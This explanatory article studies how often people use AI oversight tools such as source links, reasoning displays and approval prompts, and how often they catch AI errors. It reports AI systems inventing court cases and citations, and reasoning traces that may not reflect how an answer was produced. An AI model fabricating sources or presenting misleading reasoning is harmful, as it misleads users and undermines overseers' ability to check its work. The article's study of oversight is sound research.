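# Unused oversight tools: how often people check AI systems, and what follows for human oversight

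## What it means for an oversight tool to go unused

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people watch what an AI system produces or does and step in when it goes wrong. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. People often don't use the tools that developers supply for it, such as links to sources, displays of the system's reasoning, confidence scores, requests for approval, stored logs, and controls for overriding a decision.

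Suppose a student asks a chatbot why leaves change colour in autumn and gets an answer with ten linked sources. She reads the answer, finds it plausible and moves on without opening any of the sources. Ouyang and Narechania (2026) describe similar behaviour in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*. They had twelve undergraduates put questions of this kind to nine chatbots and judge how accurate the answers were. One chatbot, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, attached exactly ten references to every answer in their tests. Hover and click rates stayed below 25% on all nine.

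The student's answer may well have been right, but she didn't check it, even though she could have. Anyone who calls a chatbot safe because its users can check its answers is relying on a check that she never made.

### Affordances and overseers

Links, logs and override buttons are oversight affordances: features of a system or procedure that let a person check, question or stop what an AI system does. The word affordance comes from the psychologist James Gibson. Gaver (1991), in *Technology Affordances*, applied it to computer interfaces, and took affordances to be properties of the world that make an action possible for a creature equipped to take it. A cat door affords passage to a cat and not to Gaver. Affordances also exist whether or not anyone perceives them. Both points carry over to oversight. A page of program code lets a programmer check an AI system's work and lets most other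 people check nothing, and a log that nobody knows about is still there. (Writers on AI safety often use the word the other way round, as *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) does, for the resources and opportunities open to the AI system itself.)

The use rate of an oversight tool is the share of occasions on which a person who has the tool uses it. The catch rate is the share of errors, real or planted, that the person detects and stops.

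An overseer is anyone whom others rely on to check an AI system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition, in which oversight is a deliberate activity that an organisation has to designate and train people to do. By that standard the student is not an overseer, but vendors do rely on her to check their systems. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that chat products tell their users to check the answers, and AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks largely on their own) stop to ask their users for approval, "blurring the line between user and overseer".

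Overseers come in three kinds. A user, such as a student, wants the output for their own purposes. A professional reviewer already judges the kind of work the AI system does as part of their job, like a radiologist reading a scan that software has flagged. An appointed supervisor is formally assigned to watch the system, like a hospital safety officer who looks for a slow decline in the software's accuracy. One person can fill two of these roles, and Gaube and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who both uses a diagnostic tool and overrides it. Evidence does not transfer easily from one kind of overseer to another, because their circumstances differ. The student has no training and little at stake. The radiologist has expertise, authority and a queue of patients, while the safety officer may see only aggregate figures, not individual scans.

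### What non-use is not

In the strict sense, an oversight tool goes unused when it exists, the overseer could have reached and understood it, and using it would have been worth the effort, but the overseer did not use it. This differs from the older human-factors term "disuse", which means neglecting the automation rather than the check on it, and which Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, trace to work from 1997. Four other situations look much the same to an observer but call for different remedies.

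An oversight tool may go unused because it doesn't exist. Mitchell and colleagues think this is usually the case with AI agents. They say that guidelines urge users to audit outputs and prevent harm, but that the mechanisms for doing this well are "virtually absent". A harder case is a tool that exists but gives no perceptible sign of it, which Gaver calls a hidden affordance. An example would be a full record of an agent's actions, four menus deep in a settings page. It is fair to count the record as missing if a diligent person in that job, with the time the job allows, would not have found and opened it. The same test applies to overseers who know where the evidence is but must clear a case every few seconds. Similarly, Jovchevski and colleagues do not count errors caused by an unreasonable workload as automation bias, even when contrary evidence was available.

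Other tools are available but unintelligible. An agent's running record of its reasoning and actions is often long and dense, and it can grow faster than anyone can read it. Reading such a record would not let an overseer check the agent's work, so ignoring it does not count as skipping a check. But whether a tool is intelligible depends on the reader. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), programmers worked with a coding agent that sometimes delivered defective code. One participant recalled, "I understood the expected output but not all of the implementation", and accepted the code after running the tests. A stronger programmer could have understood the same code. This participant could use only part of it as a check, so only that part could have gone unused.

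Careless use is hard to separate from non-use because both let the same errors through. Someone who opens a cited page but only skims the headline has still used the link. A clearer page might help that reader, but not someone who never opens it. Approval prompts, which ask a person to allow or refuse an agent's action before the agent takes it, are a borderline case. Because the agent waits for an answer, a log will show a response to every prompt that let work continue, even if the person clicked "allow" without reading and so checked nothing. It is clearer to count the click as use and treat the failure as part of the next step, where the person should have examined the action.

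Leaving a check undone is warranted when the check would take more time and effort than its expected benefit justifies. For example, nobody needs to read ten botany pages to settle a bet about maple trees. A participant in the coding experiment is a less clear case. This person explained their lack of effort by saying, "These tasks felt low stakes". Some of the code was defective, but whether the lack of effort was warranted depends on what the participant could reasonably have expected beforehand. The evidence on that is mixed, because little was at stake in a laboratory exercise, but the instructions had warned everyone that the supplied checks covered only basic functionality.

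An overseer can also reasonably leave a tool unused because they have done the work elsewhere. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they set controls in advance and planned with the agent, as well as monitoring it live and reviewing its work afterwards. A developer who has barred an agent from accessing the customer database has less reason to read its log closely.

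Explanations of non-use often cite two psychological concepts, automation bias and habituation. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion instead of looking for evidence oneself. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak form, in which people do not consult readily accessible evidence against the suggestion, from a strong form, in which they know of the evidence and follow the suggestion anyway. Both forms require that contrary evidence exist, so a student who leaves ten sources unchecked shows non-use but not automation bias if all ten support the answer. Habituation is a weakening response to a signal that keeps repeating without consequence. A likely example is "approval fatigue", in which people who answer prompt after prompt stop paying attention to what they approve.

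### From the tool to the caught error

Before an affordance can stop an error, the overseer has to open it, look at the part that bears on the error, notice that something is wrong, and do something about it. The chance of all four is a product:

P(caught) = P(opened) × P(relevant part examined, given opened) × P(error noticed, given examined) × P(acted on, given noticed)

All the terms refer to occasions on which there is an error to find and the affordance could reveal it.

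Suppose the student's answer contains a false claim that one of the ten sources contradicts. To use invented numbers, say she opens the sources 10% of the time, reaches the relevant passage in 60% of those cases, notices the contradiction in 70% of the cases where she reaches it, and discards the claim in 90% of the cases where she notices. She then catches about 4% of such errors (0.10 × 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.038). Making contradictions so obvious that she notices every one she reaches would raise this to 5.4%, while having her open the sources every time, with nothing else changed, would raise it to 38%. In general, raising the probability of one step from *p* to 1 multiplies the whole product by 1/*p*, which is a factor of 10 for opening and about 1.4 for noticing. As long as she opens the sources only 10% of the time, improving the later steps can't raise the share of errors she catches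 above 10%.

"Nothing else changes" is a strong assumption, because a person forced to open a source may read it less carefully than one who chose to. If compulsion cut the second link from 0.60 to 0.20 (again an invented figure), the catch rate would be 12.6%, which is higher than 4% but only a third of what the simple calculation gave. The first link also varies, because people do not choose at random when to open something. With one of the interfaces in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants clicked links about 20% of the time when the AI system was wrong and 12% when it was right. The formula needs the rate for wrong answers, which an average over all answers would understate.

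Philosophers and psychologists have drawn up similar lists of conditions for effective oversight. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, hold that an overseer needs causal power over the outcome, epistemic access (knowing that the risk is there and which action would avert it), enough self-control to carry out the action, and fitting intentions. Gaube and colleagues ask whether the right information is available, whether overseers detect and interpret it correctly, and whether they have a feasible way to intervene. Neither list treats opening the tool as a separate step, though Gaube and colleagues come close when they include poor motivation among the things that impair detection. The step should be counted separately because an organisation can give overseers all the information and authority on these lists and still find that they almost never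 open the tool.

The coding experiment measures almost the whole chain. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 participants six short Python tasks each, two of which contained a silent defect, meaning that the code passed the supplied checks but broke a stated requirement. They traced what happened in the 71 usable cases. Their stages fit the four links fairly well if "opened" means doing any check beyond the compulsory one, "examined" means producing evidence that would expose the defect, and "acted on" means repairing it.

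| Link | Invented example | Silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 0.10 | 65 of 71 (0.92) |
| Relevant part examined | 0.60 | 35 of 65 (0.54) |
| Error noticed | 0.70 | 30 of 35 (0.86) |
| Acted on | 0.90 | 26 of 30 (0.87) |
| Caught | 0.04 | 26 of 71 (0.37) |

Participants repaired two more defects by other routes, for a total of 28. Almost everyone checked something, and the big loss came at the second link, where people reran an example that already worked or asked the agent to "check" its own code without naming a risk. So opening a tool is not always the weak point. The setting probably raised the opening rate, though, because these were volunteers in a laboratory, wearing eye-tracking glasses, who had just been warned about the supplied checks. Use rates are even higher when checking is the assignment. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), participants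 asked to verify claims in data-driven articles used 3.7 of the 4 available tools on average. Such figures are poor evidence of what people do when they only want an answer.

### How researchers measure the links

Researchers usually measure how often people open a tool with click and hover logs. These are easy to collect and count actual uses rather than relying on people's impressions of how often they used it. But a click does not show that anyone read the page, and the absence of a click does not show that nobody checked, since a person can glance at a source's name or run a search in another tab. Ouyang and Narechania acknowledge that cursor movements are an incomplete proxy for attention. Less logged activity can even accompany more successful checking, because reading and thinking leave few traces in a log. In the coding experiment, participants spent 62% of the time without typing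 on tasks where they repaired the silent defect, and 43% on tasks where they did not.

Eye tracking comes closer to measuring the second link because it records whether a person's gaze rested on the relevant passage, though it cannot show how the person interpreted it. Dissanayake and colleagues found that overall gaze patterns did not reliably indicate success. Pooled across participants, successful tasks had fewer fixations per minute, but among people who caught one defect and missed another, the successful task had more.

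Self-report is the only one of these measures that can easily cover checks made outside the system, but its results vary widely. In *Alignment Debt* (2025), 84.6% of respondents said that they cross-check AI outputs against external sources. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a survey by the consultancy EY in which fewer than one in three users verify AI-generated content. The gap may partly reflect who answered and what the questions counted as checking. Someone who checks one answer in twenty can truthfully claim to cross-check, so the share of people who check doesn't show how often they do it. Respondents in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reported double-checking often "to a moderate degree", which is compatible with almost any use rate.

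People are also poor judges of whether their checking worked. In the coding experiment, researchers had confidence ratings for 43 silent defects that participants failed to repair, and 34 of those ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, but only when the researchers compared the same person's ratings across tasks, not when they compared different people.

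Seeded errors, which are known faults planted among ordinary items, measure the end of the chain directly, because the researcher can count how many were caught. The result depends heavily on which faults the researcher plants. In the coding experiment, resolution rates ran from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The result also depends on whether people suspect that faults have been planted. After participants had seen their first-round results, the share of silent defects they repaired rose from 28% to 51%, and one admitted to thinking "there might be a trap". Practice may explain part of that rise. A catch rate also leaves out false alarms, so an overseer who rejected everything would score 100%. And when a seeded error gets through, the researcher can't tell which link failed without a record of what the person opened and looked at.

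## Citations and source links

A citation lets a reader check whether a source exists, whether it says what the chatbot claims, and whether it is reliable. Opening the link shows only whether the source exists, and the other two checks take reading and judgement. If the student who asked about autumn leaves had opened one of her ten links, she would have known at once whether the page existed. To learn whether it supported the chatbot's sentence, she would have had to find the relevant passage and compare the two. To learn whether the page was right about leaves, she would probably have had to look somewhere else.

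A lawyer who clicks a citation link and sees a case open can still be misled about whether the cited case exists. In June 2023 a New York federal judge ruled on sanctions against lawyers who had cited invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca*, and he attached a copy of one, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his opinion. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the two main American legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, then added the full text of the fake case, with links to other fake cases, and removed the text within a few days. Both have also occasionally linked a fake case to a real one that happens to have the same citation.

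A source from a respectable publisher may also fail to support the claim. Ouyang and Narechania scored the 1,517 references that their nine chatbots supplied, giving each one to four points for currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose (roughly, objectivity). References from the Chinese model Qwen came second for authority, with a mean of 3.22, but last for accuracy (2.27) and relevance (2.03). Part of that gap may arise because the researchers gave dead or invented references the lowest mark for accuracy and relevance but judged their authority from whatever details remained. Either way, a reader who hovers over a link and sees a name she trusts, without opening it, has learned little about whether the answer is right.

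The number of links also makes answers slow to check. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of four AI search engines, found an average of nine citations in each answer that had any, for questions on politics, health and the environment. At two minutes a source, which is too short for a careful reading, one answer would take 18 minutes to check. Quoting the supporting passage beside the claim, or having software compare the two, would reduce that time.

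### How often people open the links

The broadest data on how the public uses source links come from Google Search. Since 2024, Google has placed AI-written summaries, known as AI Overviews, at the top of many results pages. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults who had agreed to install tracking software for the Pew Research Center. In March 2025 these people made 68,879 distinct Google searches, about 18% of which produced a summary. When a page had a summary, they clicked a source cited in it in 1% of visits and an ordinary search result in 8%. When a page had no summary, they clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

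The 1% is a rough figure. The researchers reran the searches in April to see which sources each summary cited, so they may have seen slightly different summaries from the ones users saw. They counted only the first three links, and Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* notes that 88% of the summaries cited three or more sources. On a phone, the sources may also stay hidden until the user taps to see them. When a link appeared both in the summary and among the ordinary results, the researchers credited the click to the summary, which could make the figure too high. None of this seems likely to raise the figure from 1% to 20%. The drop in ordinary clicks persisted when the researchers controlled for the form of the query and for differences between people, but the data are observational and cannot show that the summaries caused it.

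Google rejected the study. In a statement quoted by PPC Land, it criticized a "flawed methodology and skewed queryset that is not representative of Search traffic" and said it sends billions of clicks to websites every day. An unrepresentative set of searches could distort the 1% figure. The billions of clicks don't contradict that figure, because Google could send that many even if almost nobody opened the sources behind its summaries. Google's head of Search, Liz Reid, gave a fuller defence in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (2025). Engadget quotes her argument that people still click through when they want to explore a topic further or buy something. If so, some of the few clicks that Pew recorded were not attempts to check the summary.

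The larger limit on the Pew figure is that most people searching Google have no oversight role. Someone who wants to know when a shop closes has little reason to read three sources, and nobody is relying on them to do it, so leaving the sources unopened is warranted non-use. The figure also combines results for correct and incorrect summaries. It is good evidence that the general public won't check AI summaries by default, but a poor guide to how people behave when checking is their job.

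People searching the scientific literature have more reason to look at sources, and they seem to open them more often. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) analyzes logs from Asta, the Allen Institute for AI's research assistant. One of Asta's tools answers scientific questions with reports that include in-text citations. Users opened the page of at least one paper in 5.5% of the reports that an AI model rated as high quality, and in 3.8% of those it rated as low quality. If people clicked mainly to check doubtful claims, one would expect the opposite. These figures exclude a lighter check, clicking a citation to see the supporting excerpt without leaving the report. These clicks became 27% more common between a user's first and fourth queries, so familiarity does not always reduce checking.

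Ouyang and Narechania's twelve students were closer to the position of an overseer, since their task was to judge accuracy, but their hover and click rates still stayed below 25% on every chatbot. The instructions did not mention references, so the students used them on their own initiative. ChatGPT drew the most engagement, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. The students were still mostly satisfied, rating most of the systems above 4 out of 5 on average. With only twelve students, one who clicked every time would alone bring the click rate to 8%, so the differences between the nine systems mean very little.

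People say they check more than this. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed US adults in May 2025 and got 890 usable answers to an open question about checking. Of these respondents, 75% reported checking at least sometimes and 13% always. But in *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026), 52% of employees reported that they never or rarely clicked the sources shown in a workplace tool's AI answers.

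Part of the gap between surveys and click logs comes from checks that people make elsewhere. A quarter of the people in Kelley and colleagues' survey mentioned comparing the output with other sources, often through a search engine. Respondents in *When Should I Trust This?* named looking things up online and reviewing the chatbot's own sources among their most common checks. In the Pew data, looking something up elsewhere would appear as another search or a move to a different site. Around two thirds of all searches ended in one of those ways, but nobody can tell how many of them were checks. Kelley and colleagues also found that 11% check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they already know, which doesn't help them catch a fluent, plausible error.

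### Trust in answers with unopened links

Links that people don't open may still do harm, because links seem to raise trust in an answer even when they are no good. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations were web pages that a search engine had returned for that answer. For others, the researchers drew them at random from the pages returned for earlier participants' questions. People trusted answers with citations more than answers without, and five citations raised trust no more than one did. The paper reports that even random citations raised trust, though less than valid ones did.

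Participants checked 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or just under 10%, and a check meant only hovering the mouse over the citation. They gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. Because participants chose what to check, this correlation could mean that checking lowered trust or, as the theory behind the experiment proposes, that people check answers they already distrust.

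The design also limits what we can conclude about the random citations. Each citation appeared as a bare number, and its web address appeared only when the participant hovered over it, so participants who never hovered saw the same thing whether the citations were random or valid. If random citations lowered trust compared with valid ones, they could have done so only among the minority who hovered.

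Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed Google's AI summaries to 4,927 participants representative of US adults. The summaries covered nine public questions, such as whether gun control affects crime and how often adults need vaccines, and participants rated them on qualities such as accuracy, completeness and trustworthiness. A randomly chosen group saw the summaries with reference links, some valid and some broken or invented. The links raised trust and willingness to share the summaries, with no significant difference between valid and invalid links.

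The effect on trust varied considerably across the nine questions and was significant for only three (jobs lost to AI, civilian oversight of police, and inflation policy). People who saw AI summaries with links clicked more and spent longer on the results than people who saw summaries without them. The links therefore prompted some scrutiny, but not enough to stop invalid links from affecting trust. However, participants had nothing at stake in their ratings, and someone who rates a summary as trustworthy may still look further before acting on it.

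### Accurate sources and wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured decisions as well as impressions and got a more encouraging result. Their 308 participants each answered eight hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with a response from a fictitious AI model, Theta, which was wrong half the time. The answer came with or without a paragraph of explanation, and with either three clickable sources or none. Every participant saw all eight combinations of correctness, explanation and sources. The sources were real, relevant and generally accurate.

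| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Opened a source when Theta was right | Opened a source when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | none offered | none offered |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | none offered | none offered |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 28.2% | 27.9% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 25.0% | 22.1% |

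People agreed with bare wrong answers more often than with bare right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation raised agreement whether Theta was right or wrong. Adding sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. The drop for wrong answers was ten points without an explanation (from 78.2% to 68.2%) and about six points with one (from 82.8% to 76.9%). The smaller drop is the better guide to real chatbots, which rarely give a bare answer.

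Whether chatbots should drop the explanation and show only sources depends on how often they are wrong. Compared with giving both, giving sources alone improved participants' accuracy by 8.7 points when Theta was wrong and reduced it by 6.5 points when Theta was right. On those figures, dropping the explanation improves overall accuracy only if the system is wrong more than about 43% of the time (6.5 ÷ (8.7 + 6.5)). Theta was wrong 50% of the time, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge was far worse than the systems of the day.

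Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one on all four of the questions that offered them. People were no more likely to open a source when Theta was wrong. When Theta gave a wrong answer with sources, participants opened one on 154 of 616 occasions (25%), and they then answered correctly 37% of the time. Opening a source can therefore have corrected at most about 9% of these wrong answers (0.25 × 0.37). The true share must be lower, because people who had no sources to open still got 19.5% of such questions right.

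Only 37% of the people who opened a source submitted the right answer, even though the page they opened was probably accurate. Perhaps they didn't reach the relevant passage, or reached it and believed Theta anyway. Among people who had sources but didn't open them, 24.2% answered correctly, though some of the difference may be due to the kind of person who opens sources. People who opened a source also took about twice as long over the question (2.1 minutes against 1.1).

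How often people clicked on sources depended heavily on the setting. The rate was 63.8% in a preliminary study, in which Kim and colleagues had 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT, but 25.8% in the online experiment. An organisation that pilots a tool with a researcher in the room could easily overestimate how often people will use it.

Kim and colleagues' results conflict less with Li and Aral's than they seem to. Sources made wrong answers look better in Kim and colleagues' experiment too. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, participants rated its justification at 3.90 out of 7 if it had sources and 2.81 if it did not. Yet they agreed with wrong answers less often when there were sources. The most likely reason is that the sources were good enough to contradict Theta, and 45 participants wrote that they went against its answer when it conflicted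 with the sources. Broken or irrelevant links would not have shown participants that Theta was wrong, and Kim and colleagues warn that such links could even do harm by making a response look more trustworthy.

### Invented citations in professional work

Lawyers have a professional duty to check what they file, and an invented case ought to be the easiest error to catch, since a search for it will usually find nothing. On 14 August 2025 Alison Bachus, a federal judge in Arizona, sanctioned a lawyer over a brief in an appeal about a denied Social Security claim. Of the 19 cases the brief cited, 12 were "fabricated, misleading, or unsupported", according to the ruling (quoted in Cronkite News, 2025). Three of them, *Brown v. Colvin*, *Wofford v. Berryhill* and *Hobbs v. Commissioner of Social Security Administration*, did not exist. Each had a case number and the initials of a real judge of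 the Arizona court, so the citations looked right, but looking up the case numbers would have exposed them.

The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes a lawyer whose filing included police testimony that ChatGPT had made up. In October 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to refund part of its fee for a government report that cited nonexistent academic papers.

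The standard count of court cases comes from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database run by Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. In late December 2025 it held about 712 decisions from around the world, roughly 90% of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 the total had reached 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal AI vendor Vaquill. In June 2026, when the database had 1,058 US cases, UNC Law Library reported that about 60% involved people representing themselves and 40% involved attorneys, which means an American lawyer was at fault in just over 400 cases.

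Charlotin's categories of error, which Pfefferkorn lists, correspond fairly well to the three things a citation lets a reader verify. Some filings cite cases that don't exist, some misquote or misrepresent real ones, and some rely on cases that a court has since overturned. Social Science Space reports that fabrications are the most common. That may be because AI systems produce them most often, because lawyers miss them most often, or because they are the easiest for anyone else to spot. An opponent can discover in a minute that a case doesn't exist, but may need an hour to show that a real case doesn't support the argument.

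An invented case in a filing is close to proof that the lawyer never looked it up, but a citation that somebody did check leaves no such trace. If a lawyer checks ten citations from a chatbot, finds that two are fake and deletes them, her brief looks like any other. The database therefore can't show how often people check citations or what share of the fake ones they catch. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents people filed over the period, so the failure rate is unknown too. The 2,184 bad documents would be a failure rate of 0.2% if the total were a million, or 22% if it were ten thousand.

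The database also omits errors that nobody caught. "We are only seeing the instances when someone got caught", the UNC librarian writes, and then only if the court reported it. Often the opposing lawyer catches the error. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York case in which a federal judge ordered an attorney to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations. If neither side checks the citations, the case may never be counted. So the threefold rise since December 2025 could mean that more people are using AI, that they are checking less, or that judges and opponents have learned what to look for.

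Some courts now want a record that citations were checked. In late May 2026, the Florida Supreme Court amended its rules to require that filings include a verification that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. A judge can hold a lawyer to that signed statement, but a lawyer could sign it without anyone having opened the cited sources.

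## Reasoning displays and confidence scores

Reasoning displays and confidence scores come from the AI system itself, unlike a cited document, which somebody else wrote. A reasoning display shows the steps the system wrote out before answering, or a summary of them. A confidence score is a number, word or colour that rates how likely the answer is to be right. Both take less effort to consult than a linked page because they sit beside the answer. But a system that has a fact wrong may well repeat the mistake in its reasoning and give the answer just as high a score. If the student who asked about autumn leaves opened the chatbot's reasoning, she might find a sensible account of how shorter days lead to the breakdown of chlorophyll, but she would still have to look elsewhere to learn whether the facts in it were true. So it matters both whether people look at these displays and whether they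 go on to check the facts.

### What users see of the reasoning

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought, often called a trace, before they answer. A product may show the whole trace, show only a summary, or put either one in a panel that stays closed until the user clicks it. DeepSeek's R1 exposes its raw traces to users, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models write a summary for people to read instead, according to Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*

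There seem to be no published figures on how often people open these panels, though the companies that run chat products could calculate the rate from their logs. The closest public evidence is a few remarks by laboratory participants. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) describes tests of Hippo, an interface that turns a chain of thought into a tree that people can edit. One participant admitted to skimming the reasoning in the ordinary display. Another called seeing the reasoning "so important", and others didn't think they needed to see the steps. These remarks make a low rate of use plausible, but they aren't enough to estimate it.

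Raw traces also take effort to read. Bhambri and colleagues gave 100 people five worked questions about which events overlapped in time. A quarter read R1's raw traces, and another quarter read summaries of under 100 words. On a scale of 1 to 5, readers rated the raw traces 4.65 for mental demand and 4.58 for frustration, compared with 2.87 and 2.04 for the summaries. Those who read the summaries also rated their own understanding higher (4.55 against 3.46).

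The summaries may have been a little too reassuring. Readers rated them 4.54 for having "no major gaps or missing reasoning steps", compared with 3.33 for the raw traces. But a summary of a long trace in under 100 words has to leave steps out. Each group saw only one kind of text, so the people reading summaries couldn't tell what was missing. Nobody in the study had to find a mistake, so the ratings measure how the text felt to read, not how well it helps people catch errors.

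People who try to find mistakes in long traces sometimes give up. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), participants complained that the traces were too long and repetitive and had no summary. Some treated the trace as a list of claims and checked individual steps through a web search or against what they already knew. This is a real use of a trace, but it takes a lot of effort.

### Finding errors in the steps

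The layout of a trace affects what people find in it. For *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), Lim, Shin and Hong showed 50 people from university classes the same problems in six formats, all written by OpenAI's GPT-5. The problems involved arithmetic, logic or facts from several documents. The researchers planted a single error in some traces, either a wrong calculation or a false premise. Participants had to name the faulty step, say there was no error, or say they couldn't tell. At the end they voted for the most helpful format, and five saw no difference.

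| Format | Flagged a planted error | Named the right step | Flagged sound reasoning | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 26 | 3 of 24 | 3 |
| Plain step-by-step | 22 of 24 | 21 of 24 | 2 of 26 | 11 |
| Several attempts and a majority vote | 43 of 46 | 30 of 46 | 13 of 104 | 0 |
| A plan, then its execution | 23 of 24 | 12 of 24 | 5 of 26 | 13 |
| Subproblems solved in order | 24 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 5 of 24 | 11 |
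| A general template, then its application | 26 of 27 | 12 of 27 | 4 of 23 | 7 |

Almost everyone noticed that something was wrong, whatever the format, but people were better at finding the wrong step when they saw plain steps. They identified it for 88% of the planted errors, compared with only 50% when they saw a plan followed by its execution. (Lim and colleagues give 95.5% and 57.1%, because they leave out people who didn't point to any step.) People who only have to accept or reject an answer may do equally well with either format, but those who have to repair it would do better with plain steps, since blaming the wrong step can waste time or even lead them to break something that was correct.

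Lim and colleagues stress that people preferred structured formats to the plain one that served them better. The votes support this only weakly, because the plan won by 13 to 11. It is more telling that 16 people chose the list of subproblems as best for evaluating a solution critically, although it had the highest rate of false alarms. Even so, the gap between it and the plain steps was only three responses. The two formats also contained different errors, since the researchers planted factual errors only in the subproblem and template formats. The comparison between plain steps and the plan doesn't have that problem.

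These detection rates are close to a best case. The participants knew they were looking for errors, and the traces averaged about four steps, far fewer than a reasoning model writes on a hard problem. A trace may also not reflect the computation that produced the answer, and careful reading would not reveal the mismatch.

On a separate set of problems, Lim and colleagues asked people whether they would verify the reasoning before using it for a real decision, on a scale from 1 ("definitely") to 5 (would not). Direct answers averaged 1.84, and the five formats with more reasoning averaged between 2.30 and 2.64. People still leaned towards verifying, but less when they had steps to read. That fits the worry that people read the reasoning instead of checking the facts, although what people say they would do is weak evidence of what they do.

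### Confident wording and missing steps

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, found much lower detection rates in a larger and less practised group. In the study, 800 online workers each judged one case. Each worker saw a picture, a short moral scenario, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the model's reasoning. The researchers had either left the reasoning sound, removed a necessary step, added a contradiction, or invented a detail. They asked each worker whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

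Workers flagged 69% of the contradictions and 66% of the invented details, but only 39% of the missing steps. They also flagged 15.5% of the sound chains, so some of that 39% was probably guesswork. To notice a missing step, a reader has to work out what the argument needed, whereas a contradiction is visible in the text.

Missing steps were also the most common fault when Park and colleagues examined what six current models wrote about such scenarios. Roughly 56% to 68% of the chains had omissions. This is awkward for products that display summaries, since a summary drops steps on purpose. Most of the dropped steps will be harmless, but readers will struggle to spot the ones that are not.

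The researchers also varied the tone of the reasoning, adding words such as "might" and "possibly" to make it hedged, or "definitely" and "clear" to make it confident. Workers reported an error in 50.4% of the hedged chains, 47.0% of those in the original wording and 40.5% of the confident ones. The drop for confident wording was statistically significant but modest. These figures seem to cover sound chains as well as faulty ones, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms, though Park and colleagues found the effect strongest for missing steps. Trust hardly changed, at 2.56 out of 7 for hedged reasoning and 2.70 for the other two. A company that tested a more assertive style by asking users how much they trusted the system would have seen no change and missed the drop in reported errors.

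Faulty reasoning lowered trust mainly among the people who noticed the fault. They rated their trust at 1.99, while people who missed it gave 3.12, close to the 3.23 for sound reasoning. Noticing errors may make people trust less, but the influence could also run the other way, because someone who dislikes a moral verdict has more reason to search the argument for a flaw. Park and colleagues don't claim to have settled which explanation is right.

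### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a theory of why explanations so often fail to improve decisions. It argues that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, which spelling out the system's reasoning doesn't do by itself. It adds that most tasks don't allow easy verification even with an explanation, which limits how much any explanation could help.

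Suppose that checking an answer from scratch takes ten minutes. An explanation that points to the one sentence that settles the question might cut this to a minute. With an explanation that describes what influenced the system, the check still takes ten minutes, plus the time spent reading the explanation.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 208 online participants assessed eight claims with the help of an AI system. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. The system judged this false, with 31% certainty. Participants could click to open two short pieces of evidence in the same window, and then chose whether to use the system's verdict or do more research.

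One group got an explanation of the verdict that quoted the first piece of evidence, according to which a windmill on a good site could pay back the energy in three years or less. A reader can find that sentence in seconds, and it settles the claim. A second group got an explanation of the system's certainty, which included the fact that the words "expended to" in the evidence matched "invested in building" in the claim. This may well describe what influenced the model, but it gives a reader no reason to accept or reject the verdict. The third group got only the verdict and the score.

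If Fok and Weld are right, the explanation of the verdict should have helped most.

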